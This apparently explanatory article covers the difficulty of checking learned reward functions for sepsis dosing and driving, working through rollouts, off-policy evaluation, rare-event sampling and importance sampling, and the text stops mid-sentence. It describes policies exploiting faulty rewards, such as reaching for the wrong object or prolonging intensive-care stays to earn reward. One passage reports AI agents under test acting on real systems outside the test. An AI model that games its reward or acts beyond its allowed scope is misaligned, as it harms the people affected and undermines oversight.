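# Why trial runs and off-policy evaluation are hard to use for checking learned reward functions where errors do harm

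## What it means to check a learned reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. It is easy to write for chess, because the game's rules determine who wins. It is much harder to write for treating a patient or driving through a town, because people care about many things at once and cannot list them all. Researchers therefore often fit the reward function to recordings of experts at work, people's choices between two courses of events, or ratings. The result is a learned reward function.

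A learned reward function can be wrong, and a program that optimises a wrong one learns the wrong behaviour, so someone has to check the function before relying on it. The usual check is to train a program on the function and watch what it does. The program's mistakes do little harm in a video game but may kill patients in a hospital.

### A dosing controller for intensive care

Sepsis, an uncontrolled reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a standard test case for reinforcement learning in medicine. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Tan, Chan and colleagues trained controllers on hospital records to recommend doses of both in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). The terms in this section come from their set-up.

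The state is the information the controller has about the patient at one time step. It consists of 48 variables, such as blood pressure, lactate and urine output, summarised over four-hour intervals. An action is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The controller has a policy in this sense, and so do clinicians in their ordinary practice. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one stay. Tan and colleagues follow each patient for at most 72 hours, or 18 steps. A rollout is a run of a policy, in the world or in a simulator, that produces a trajectory.

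The reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s') to each step, where s is the state, a the action and s' the state that follows. The return is the discounted sum of these numbers over one run:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward on the eighteenth step counts for about 84% as much as the same reward on the first.

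As an invented example, suppose the true reward (the scoring rule that reflects what the people concerned want) is +1 for a patient who survives and −1 for one who dies, with no discounting. If the best possible policy keeps 80 of every 100 patients alive, its expected return is 0.6. A policy that keeps 75 alive has an expected return of 0.5. Its regret, the true return lost by following it instead of the best policy, is 0.1, which here means five more deaths per 100 patients.

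Survival alone poorly captures what people want from intensive care. Tan and colleagues point out that two survivors may differ markedly in complications, recovery and long-term prognosis, so they learn a reward instead of writing one.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations or preferences

One source of data is recorded expert behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which that behaviour scores well. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used it in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* to infer what clinicians aim at when they take patients off a ventilator and set sedative doses. In a common version, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its summed reward. Fitting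 adjusts the reward to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The method rests on strong assumptions, and *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists three for clinical use: that clinicians act optimally or nearly so, that a coherent reward lies behind their actions, and that the records cover enough of their decisions. Tan and colleagues doubt that real practice meets the optimality assumption, because expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary.

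The other main source is comparisons. Someone looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, and a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, connects the pick to the reward:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Tan and colleagues had no clinicians comparing stays in pairs, so they used a language model to grade each stay from its discharge summary. Grades ran from 1 (death after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery), and the stay with the higher grade in each pair counted as preferred. Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries.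 On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the language model was 0.910, compared with 0.917 among themselves, so the model's grades are about as reliable as a doctor's. But each grade covers a whole stay, and the fitting procedure still has to work out which doses contributed to it.

### Why many rewards fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinite data, whether demonstrations or comparisons, generally fits several reward functions. In an extreme case, a reward that is the same at every step of a task without an end makes all policies equally good, so it fits any expert's demonstrations. More realistically, an optimal expert's demonstrations put almost no constraint on the reward in states the expert never visits, except that entering those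 states must not become attractive. If good clinicians never let a patient's blood pressure fall below some level, their records contain little information about how bad it is to be below it.

Preference comparisons can also miss differences in reward that change the optimal policy. Suppose two 24-hour stretches of treatment have six steps each, and one point is added to the reward for every step. Both stretches gain six points, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. Yet a controller that receives an extra point for each further four hours in intensive care can raise its return by prolonging the stay. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks of variable length, rewards that differ only by a constant can give identical preference data but different optimal policies. Comparisons of single steps also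 can't identify the discount factor γ, because the choices are the same for every value of γ, even though changing γ may change which policy is optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The best-known harmless kind is potential shaping, which turns a reward R into another reward R' by the formula

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that gives a number to each state, with zero for states that end the run. Let Φ be 10 for a stable patient and 0 for a patient in shock, and let R be 0 for every step before the last. Under R', a step from shock to stability scores 9.9, a step from stability back into shock scores −10, and a step on which a stable patient stays stable scores −0.1. R' looks quite different from R, but both have the same best policy. When the discounted shaping terms are summed over a run, the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels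 the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The end term, γᵀΦ(s_T), is zero if the run has ended and shrinks towards zero if it goes on for ever. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the patient's condition before the first dose, so every policy loses the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number. So raw reward values cannot be compared. Two learned functions may differ by ten points on the same dose for the same patient and still recommend the same treatment in every case.

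Other ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that after a certain dose a patient in shock has an even chance of stabilising. One reward function gives 0 whatever happens, and another gives +10 if the patient stabilises and −10 if not. Both average zero, so an expert who maximises expected return acts the same under either, and demonstrations can't be used to distinguish them. In a hospital where the same dose stabilises 80% of patients, the averages are 0 and 6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fitted the old data perfectly may have any expected value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so a reward that depends only on the current state and the dose, like the one Tan and colleagues fit, avoids this particular problem.

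### The reward, the training and the deployed policy

People who say they have evaluated a reward may have checked whether the reward is right, whether training optimised it, or whether the resulting policy is safe to deploy. One of these checks can succeed while another fails. A drug-dosing controller with an excellent reward may dose badly because the training algorithm never found a good policy. Another may perfectly optimise a reward that leaves out kidney damage. A controller that has a good reward and optimises it well in one hospital may still do harm in another, where the patients differ.

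*CriticHack* (2026) documents such a split in robotics, using a learned reward that scores what a camera sees. The reward separated successful attempts from failed ones, and the robot's success rate rose during training, so the reward passed the two customary checks. But during the same training, the robot acted on the wrong object more often, both in simulation and on a physical machine. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, while reaching for the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, a fault hidden by the reward's overall accuracy. Optimisation therefore turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures.

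*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures only how closely the learned reward's ranking of a set of trajectories matches that of a known true reward. It leaves out policy training because training is resource-intensive in the environments studied and finding an optimal policy there is intractable. Tan and colleagues do train policies, and try to isolate the effect of the reward by using the same algorithm, network and settings for every reward they compare. This control is sensible but incomplete, because the same algorithm may work well with a reward that gives feedback at every step and badly with one that gives it only at death or discharge. The weaker policy would then reflect the training as well as the reward.

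### Four ways of checking, and the stated difficulty

In the rollout method, evaluators train a policy on the learned reward and judge how it behaves in the world or in a simulator. They can observe the behaviour directly, but a bad run may result from either the reward or the training.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from records of decisions made under another policy, such as clinicians' usual practice, so no patient has to receive the new policy's doses. Many versions give each record an importance weight, which is larger the more likely the recorded actions are under the new policy relative to the old one.

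A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. The EPIC distance and its successor DARD first remove the effects of shaping and scale, so the remaining differences are more likely to matter.

In a check by human judgement, people who know the task review the reward's scores or the behaviour it produces. This needs no formula for the true reward, but it can find only the faults that people can see.

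*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists all four and says that in many cases, especially in medicine and autonomous driving, online rollouts "cannot be executed". It cites no source for this. As a fallback it considers off-policy evaluation, which it says makes it hard to tell whether an error came from learning the reward or learning the policy, and requires access to the true rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker claim about rollouts. It calls the need to run experimental policies "often prohibitive" in driving and healthcare, citing a single reference from 2005, and also warns that off-policy evaluation can obscure the source of an error.

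Other checks besides off-policy evaluation also need a true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the rollout method as scoring runs with the known true reward, and measuring a learned reward's distance from the true one requires knowing the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, say that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Tan and colleagues had a related problem. Off-policy evaluation estimates value under one fixed reward, but each of their policies came from a different reward, so they judged a comparison across rewards ill-posed. They instead examined whether patients did better when the clinicians' doses happened to be close to a policy's recommendations, and they present the results as associations, without claiming causation.

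"Often prohibitive" is also a weaker claim than "cannot be executed". A trial is prohibitive when it costs too much or puts people at too much risk, and both can change with the trial's design. Hospitals test new treatments on patients in stages and under supervision, and companies drive automated cars on public roads with a person ready to take over. The survey gives no evidence on whether a policy trained on a learned reward can be tested in the same ways.

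## Training a policy on the reward and running it

In the rollout method, evaluators freeze the learned reward, train a policy on it, and run the policy many times from starting states like those it will meet in use. In a benchmark, where the true reward is known, they average the true return. Elsewhere they count outcomes that matter to people, such as deaths or collisions. Gleave and colleagues find this method in the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

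### The case for running the policy

Running a policy shows what its decisions lead to. In the sepsis example, a dose changes the patient's blood pressure, which changes the next dose, and small errors can build up over 18 steps. An evaluator who runs the policy on 1,000 patients observes the outcomes of these sequences of decisions and can average them. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate how likely clinicians were to give the same doses, or guess what would have followed from doses that no clinician gave.

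The runs also test the policy itself, which is what the hospital will use to set doses. An error in the reward function that never affects a dose harms nobody. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) argues for stricter tests, but concedes that someone who only needs a policy that works passably well in the exact training environment can keep the policy and throw the reward away, though it wouldn't call that reward learning.

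A less obvious advantage is that training can lead the policy to the reward's mistakes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for PointMaze, a simulated maze in which a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert's runs almost never go near that spot, so a reward distance computed on those runs doesn't distinguish Mirage from the true reward. But a policy trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward, presumably because the Mirage policy went to that spot instead of the goal.

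### Bad runs from good rewards, good runs from bad ones

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when a good reward leads to bad runs because training failed. Researchers with a benchmark can guard against this by running the same algorithm on the true reward. In PointMaze, the algorithm solved the maze with the true reward, so the fault lies with the Mirage reward. Outside benchmarks, nobody has a true reward to train on, so this control is not available.

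Evaluators can still sometimes tell a training error from a reward error, without knowing the true reward, by comparing the new policy with a familiar one. They can use the learned reward to compute the return of the new policy's runs and of clinicians' usual treatment on similar patients. If the clinicians' treatment scores higher, the training has failed, because the algorithm missed behaviour that earns more of the reward it was meant to maximise. The reward may be wrong as well. If the new policy scores higher but more of its patients die, the reward ranks the two the wrong way round, at least for anyone who cares mainly about survival.

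The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a policy that can reach three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as the user wants, so every run looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, which the user likes least. In a hospital, A, B and C could be three drugs, and the pharmacy could run out of A.

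The same thing can happen when every state stays reachable and only the odds change. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the policy intends, both rewards have the same best policy, which walks along the middle row. An evaluator who watched the runs could conclude that the rewards were equivalent. On a slippery floor, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row if the risk of slipping is high enough, because falling off the edge loses 4 points and walking along the top row loses 1. In a simplified one-step version, a probability p of slipping loses 4p points on average, so the detour is better once p exceeds 25%. The best policies for Path and Cliff then differ, but no number of runs on a dry floor would show this.

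Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions that occur during testing. How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. A hospital that will use one fixed policy on patients like those in the test can tolerate a reward that is wrong about situations that never arise. Those errors become a problem if the hospital plans to retrain on the same reward later or share it with another hospital.

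### Training a new policy from scratch

Many researchers judge a learned reward by the policy they trained while the reward was still being learned, instead of freezing the reward and training a new policy on it. McKinney and colleagues say that earlier work mostly took this shortcut, which can make a poor reward look good.

The clearest numbers come from PointMaze. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one with a reward that depends only on the state and one with a reward that also depends on the action. This method trains a reward to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's, while training the policy to make the two hard to distinguish. For comparison, they also fitted one reward directly to samples of the true reward and another to preferences between trajectories. They then trained new policies on every reward, both in the original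 maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the policies' average true return, with values closer to zero being better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, original maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to samples of the true reward | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
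| Adversarial, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two adversarial rewards look as good as the true reward when judged by the policies trained alongside them, but new policies trained on them do about as badly as policies trained on Mirage, which the researchers designed to be wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards are reasonable on the transitions the original policy makes but poor on those a policy makes early in training. The last column also contains a small false negative, because the true reward produced a worse policy than the reward fitted to preferences when the wall was moved. No reward can beat the true one if training works perfectly, so differences of about a point in this table probably reflect the training.

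McKinney and colleagues looked for the same failure in rewards learned from preferences. They simulated the person who compares trajectories, drawing each choice from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward. Because they knew the true reward, they could score every policy exactly. One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They repeatedly trained a policy on the current reward, had the simulated person compare stretches of its running, and updated the reward. They varied how long the policy trained between comparisons, up to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

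When the original policy trained for longer, it ran better, but new policies trained on the learned reward ran worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a well-trained policy supplies only examples of good running. The reward function would then have plenty of data for distinguishing good running from very good running but little for distinguishing a fall from a stumble, so it would guide a new policy poorly while that policy was still falling over. The effect did not appear in their simpler grid tasks.

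One of those grid tasks failed in a different way. The grid has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward is given for staying in the inner room. Policies mostly stayed there during training, so the learned reward had little data about the outer room, and its neural network sometimes gave squares in that room very high scores by accident. A new policy that found such a square could settle on it. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. Averaging five networks instead of one shrank the accidental peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as its original. The original policies did about the same with one network or five, so checking only them would not have shown which reward could safely be used to train a new policy.

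McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple and that remedies from small experiments may not carry over to large ones. Even so, retraining from scratch is the more thorough test of a reward. It is also the riskier one where errors do harm, because a new policy begins by acting more or less at random, and nobody can let it try random doses on patients. In medicine, retraining can therefore only take place in a simulator or on old records, and any trial on patients will test a finished policy.

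### How many runs it takes

Testing even a finished policy may take more runs than anyone can pay for. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often people to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failure may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. In a hospital or on a road, failures can kill people, and rarer failures take more runs to measure.

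Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, evaluators need enough clean runs that a policy with failure rate p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The result, known as the rule of three, is that n runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean runs, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

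The 30,000 runs are enough only if none of them fails. If one does, the total rises to about 47,000. A policy that is safe enough can also fail the test by chance. One that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as the claim requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. The results also apply only to the policy and conditions tested. If the evaluators change the reward and retrain, they have a new policy and must start the count again.

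Common harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. In the invented sepsis example, 80 of every 100 patients survived under the best policy and 75 under a worse one. A conventional trial, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, needs about 1,100 patients in each group, which is large but not unusual. The number of runs needed is therefore a weaker objection in intensive care, where many patients die under any treatment, than in driving, where almost every trip ends safely.

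*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the standard calculation of how many miles driverless cars would have to drive on the road to show that they are safe. Its benchmark is the 2013 rate for American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
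|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three, with miles in place of runs. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. For the middle row, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a precise enough estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. If driverless cars were only 5% better than people, the 11 billion miles in the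 bottom row would become 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove a low death rate before release by driving the cars.

### What driverless cars have shown since

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has driven almost the distance in the top row. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes than the human rate would have produced, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

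Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it because Waymo publishes the underlying data and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. Waymo takes human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police miss some human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury figure, so the comparison for serious crashes probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

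The result came so quickly because the reduction was large, at 95%, and because serious crashes are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles is for showing a 20% reduction in deaths. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show a rate below the human 0.21 per million miles.

It is still unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries. The 275 million miles in the table would show a death rate no higher than the human one only if nobody had died in them and the national average were the right benchmark. Waymo advises against using that average because crash rates vary widely from place to place. Its fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 (Waymo's count was 170.7 million at the end of 2025). At that pace,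 the fleet would take about 44 years to cover 8.8 billion miles.

A larger fleet would shorten the wait. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The message's arithmetic is correct, but a fleet of that size would already be in general use, so the public would be taking part in the test.

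Waymo's record shows that developers can run driving policies in the world, but not that they can use such runs to approve a policy in advance. Waymo describes the record as retrospective validation and says that it uses other means to decide, before release, whether a version of its software is ready. The record also covers a whole driving system, and several versions of it because the company keeps releasing new software, so it is not a test of a reward function. Someone with five candidate rewards and no idea which is best could not use this method to choose among them.

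### Simulators and rare-event sampling

Testing in a simulator avoids the harm and most of the cost. Evaluators can retrain from scratch, change the conditions and repeat a crash as often as they like. Some reward faults show up in simulation, such as the wrong-object failures in *CriticHack*, which also appeared on a physical robot.

Plain simulation still needs as many runs as the rule of three requires, but evaluators can also make rare events common in a simulator. Suppose that another driver brakes suddenly once in 10,000 encounters, and that this causes most crashes. The evaluators can make the simulated driver brake suddenly in half of all encounters, then count each resulting crash as one five-thousandth of a crash, because sudden braking is 5,000 times as likely in the simulator as in reality. The estimate is correct on average and takes far fewer runs.

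Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, automate the choice of what to make common. They treat the surroundings as an opponent that learns which behaviour leads to a crash, and they correct for the changed behaviour at every step. In their hardest driving test, a car turns left across an intersection while another car approaches, and the two collide in 1.7 of every million attempts. The method's estimate settled after about 1,000 simulated attempts. Xu and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would take about 1.76 million, which is again the rule of three (3 divided by 1.7 per million).

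The saving is real, but the estimates are rough. Over five repetitions, they averaged about 2.8 per million with a standard deviation of 2.9 per million. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of a few in a million from one in a thousand, but not 2 in a million from 4 in a million.

A rival method in the same test produced crashes more often than Xu and colleagues' method did, yet its estimate of the crash probability was practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it kept repeating the kinds of crash it had found and missed the others. An evaluator who saw so many simulated crashes might well think the search had been thorough.

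The correction in these methods also depends on knowing how likely each event is in reality. Xu and colleagues assume a simulator in which they know the other car's behaviour and can adjust it. If the simulator sets the probability of sudden braking at 1 in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate will be wrong by up to a factor of ten, however many runs the evaluators make. Path and Cliff show how the same kind of error affects a check of the reward. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour in a simulator with a dry floor, but not in a world with a wet floor.

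The gap between simulator and reality is probably worse in medicine than in driving. Engineers know the physics of braking and can measure how a car responds, but nobody has equations that predict how a particular patient in septic shock will respond to a particular dose. A simulated patient therefore has to be built largely from hospital records, and running a policy on one is a way of estimating from those records, although it looks like direct observation. The records contain few examples of doses that clinicians avoid, so if a new policy recommends such doses, the simulator's predictions will be mostly guesswork.

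A simulated test can also affect real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had acted on real computer systems outside the test. Those were tests of the models' abilities, not of reward functions, and a policy treating a simulated patient on an isolated computer could not do the same. The incidents are relevant here only because people often defend simulated trials by saying that nothing real is at stake, which depends on how well the test is isolated.

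### Collecting real data under a safety limit

Evaluators can get real outcomes by running a different policy from the new one. Suppose the new policy gives an unusual dose to 1 patient in 100, and most of the uncertainty about the policy's value comes from that dose's effects. Evaluators would learn faster by giving the dose to 1 patient in 10 and counting each of those results a tenth as much. But ten times as many patients would then receive it, so the faster test would also do more harm if the dose is dangerous.

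Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on that harm. They give every action a cost as well as a reward and look for the data-collecting policy that yields the most precise estimate, subject to

expected cost of collecting the data ≤ (1 + ε) × expected cost of running the new policy

where ε is the extra harm that the evaluators will accept. In their experiments they set ε to zero, so that collecting data could cost no more than running the new policy would. They prove that the estimate is right on average and at least as precise, for the same number of runs, as the estimate from running the new policy directly.

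In simulated grid tasks, each run of Chen and colleagues' method cost about 15% less than a run of the new policy, while each run of a competing method designed only for precision cost about 60% more. Running the new policy directly reached a given accuracy at a total cost of 1,000. The competing method reached the same accuracy at a cost of 880, and Chen and colleagues' method at 425. In five simulated robot tasks, their method saved between 25% and 58% of the cost of direct running.

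These results weaken the assumption that a test of a policy must do as much harm as the policy itself. The test may still be unacceptable, because the limit on its harm is relative to the harm the new policy would do. If the new policy would kill 5 more patients in 100 than usual care, a data-collecting policy could kill just as many and still satisfy the limit. A policy trained on a faulty reward might be this dangerous. Chen and colleagues considered a fixed limit instead, but point out that there may be no policy that satisfies it. Their limit also applies to the average run, so single runs can go much worse.

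The method is also awkward for checking rewards because someone has to supply the cost function and the reward that the evaluation uses. People who could not write down the reward may not be able to write down the cost function either, and one that leaves out kidney damage will not protect patients from it. Chen and colleagues also need existing records to design the data-collecting policy, and when there are too few, they recommend running the new policy directly. All their experiments were in simulation.

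### Supervised and staged trials

Companies tested self-driving cars on public roads long before the cars were safe enough to drive alone. Kalra and Paddock describe how a trained operator takes control when something is about to go wrong, and engineers later work out what the car would have done without help and whether it would have crashed. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode this way, with 11 crashes, 2 of which injured someone. Kalra and Paddock also recommend pilot studies before widespread use, with regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

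Supervision reduces the harm but makes the policy's behaviour harder to observe directly. Once the operator takes the wheel, the outcome depends on the operator's driving, and the engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done. That reconstruction relies on the modelling assumptions that running the policy was supposed to avoid. This matters most in dangerous moments, because that is when the operator steps in.

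A dosing policy can go through similar stages. It can begin as advice that a doctor is free to reject, and later it might set doses within a narrow range that doctors consider safe, then within a wider one. In 2023, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of a learned insulin-dosing policy in patients. Insulin is a favourable case because blood sugar responds within hours, staff can measure it cheaply, and they can often correct a bad dose before it does lasting damage. In sepsis, the outcome that matters most is death, which is irreversible. The insulin trial therefore refutes the claim by Kaufmann and colleagues that online rollouts "cannot be executed" in medicine, if the claim means all of medicine, but it is weak evidence about intensive care.

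A first trial also gives only weak evidence of safety. If 20 patients go through it without serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is still about 14%. Investigators accept such small numbers because the early stages are meant to catch gross errors before more patients are at risk. Each stage can justify only a slightly larger next one, so the whole sequence may take years. That is reasonable for a policy that a hospital intends to use, but far too slow for choosing among a dozen candidate rewards, each with its own trained policy. Making such choices is a large part of developing rewards.

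Before the first stage can begin, someone also has to judge, without trial results, that the policy is probably safe. Hospitals can run the policy silently, letting it compute doses for real patients while clinicians treat them as usual. This harms nobody and quickly exposes absurd recommendations. But the patients' outcomes all result from the clinicians' doses, so evaluators still have to estimate what would have happened under the policy's doses.

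## Estimating the policy's value from existing records

Hospitals hold records of thousands of patients whom clinicians treated in different ways, and some of those patients happened to receive the doses a new policy would have chosen. Off-policy evaluation relies on these patients' records. The new policy is called the target policy (π), and the clinicians' usual practice, which produced the records, is called the behaviour policy (μ).

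The main argument for the method is that it exposes nobody to the target policy. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists automatic anaesthesia among the applications held back by the danger of running a bad policy. Evaluators can also reuse the same records. If they have a dozen candidate rewards, they can train a policy on each and estimate the value of all twelve policies without waiting for new patients.

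Off-policy evaluation also offers some guarantees. Under stated assumptions, some of its estimates are right on average, and evaluators can calculate a value that the policy's true return will probably exceed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) presents this lower bound as a way to give users confidence in a newly proposed policy. These guarantees concern the return under whatever reward the evaluator supplies, and choosing that reward is a separate problem.

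### Reweighting the records

Suppose the target policy always gives a certain kind of patient the high dose, and clinicians give it half the time. The records then contain half as many high doses as the target policy would produce, so the evaluator counts each of them twice. This is importance sampling. For a whole stay, the evaluator multiplies the ratios for all the steps:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

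Here π(a|s) and μ(a|s) are the probabilities of action a in state s under the two policies, and w is the record's importance weight. A trajectory's probability also depends on how patients respond to each dose, but the response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the evaluator doesn't need a model of septic shock.

Ordinary importance sampling averages the weighted returns of n records:

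V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

This estimate is right on average under two conditions. One is overlap: clinicians must sometimes take each action the target policy might take. Without overlap, some of the target policy's trajectories can never appear in the records, so they add nothing to the sum. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to be nonnegative, so missing trajectories can only make the estimate too low.

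The other condition is that the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. Clinicians don't write down how likely they were to give another dose, so evaluators have to estimate the probabilities from the records. These estimates can be wrong if something unrecorded influenced both the dose and the outcome.

### How quickly the records run out

Suppose the target policy always gives one particular dose, and clinicians give that dose half the time, whatever the patient's state. Each matching step doubles a record's weight, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. After 10 steps, 1 record in 1,024 matches throughout and has a weight of 1,024. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about 10 with nonzero weight.

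If 80% of patients survive under the target policy, about 8 of those 10 survived. The ordinary estimate is then 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%, which is close to the truth. But about one time in four, chance produces 10 or more matching survivors, and even 10 would give an estimate of 102%.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible answers like this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

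V = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In this example, the weighted importance sampling estimate is the survival rate among the matching patients. Its standard error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ordinary estimate. In general, weighted importance sampling is slightly wrong on average when there are few records, but it varies less than the ordinary estimate.

The table repeats the calculation for other lengths of stay and levels of agreement. The last column is the approximate 95% margin of error of the weighted estimate when the true survival rate is 80%.

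| Steps | Chance that clinicians give the target's dose at each step | Share of records that match throughout | Weight of each match | Matches in 10,000 records | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10 | ±25 points |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.0004% | 262,144 | 0.04 | – |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 87 | 115 | ±7 points |
| 18 | 0.9 | 15% | 6.7 | 1,500 | ±2 points |

With 10,000 records of 20 steps each, importance sampling can't reliably distinguish a policy that saves 80 patients in 100 from one that saves 75, even when clinicians agree with the target policy 80% of the time. It probably can if they agree 90% of the time and each record has 18 steps, the length of Tan and colleagues' sepsis records. Importance sampling therefore works best for policies that differ little from current practice.

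If the target policy sometimes gives one dose and sometimes another, the weights are unequal and counting matches no longer works. Evaluators then use the effective sample size:

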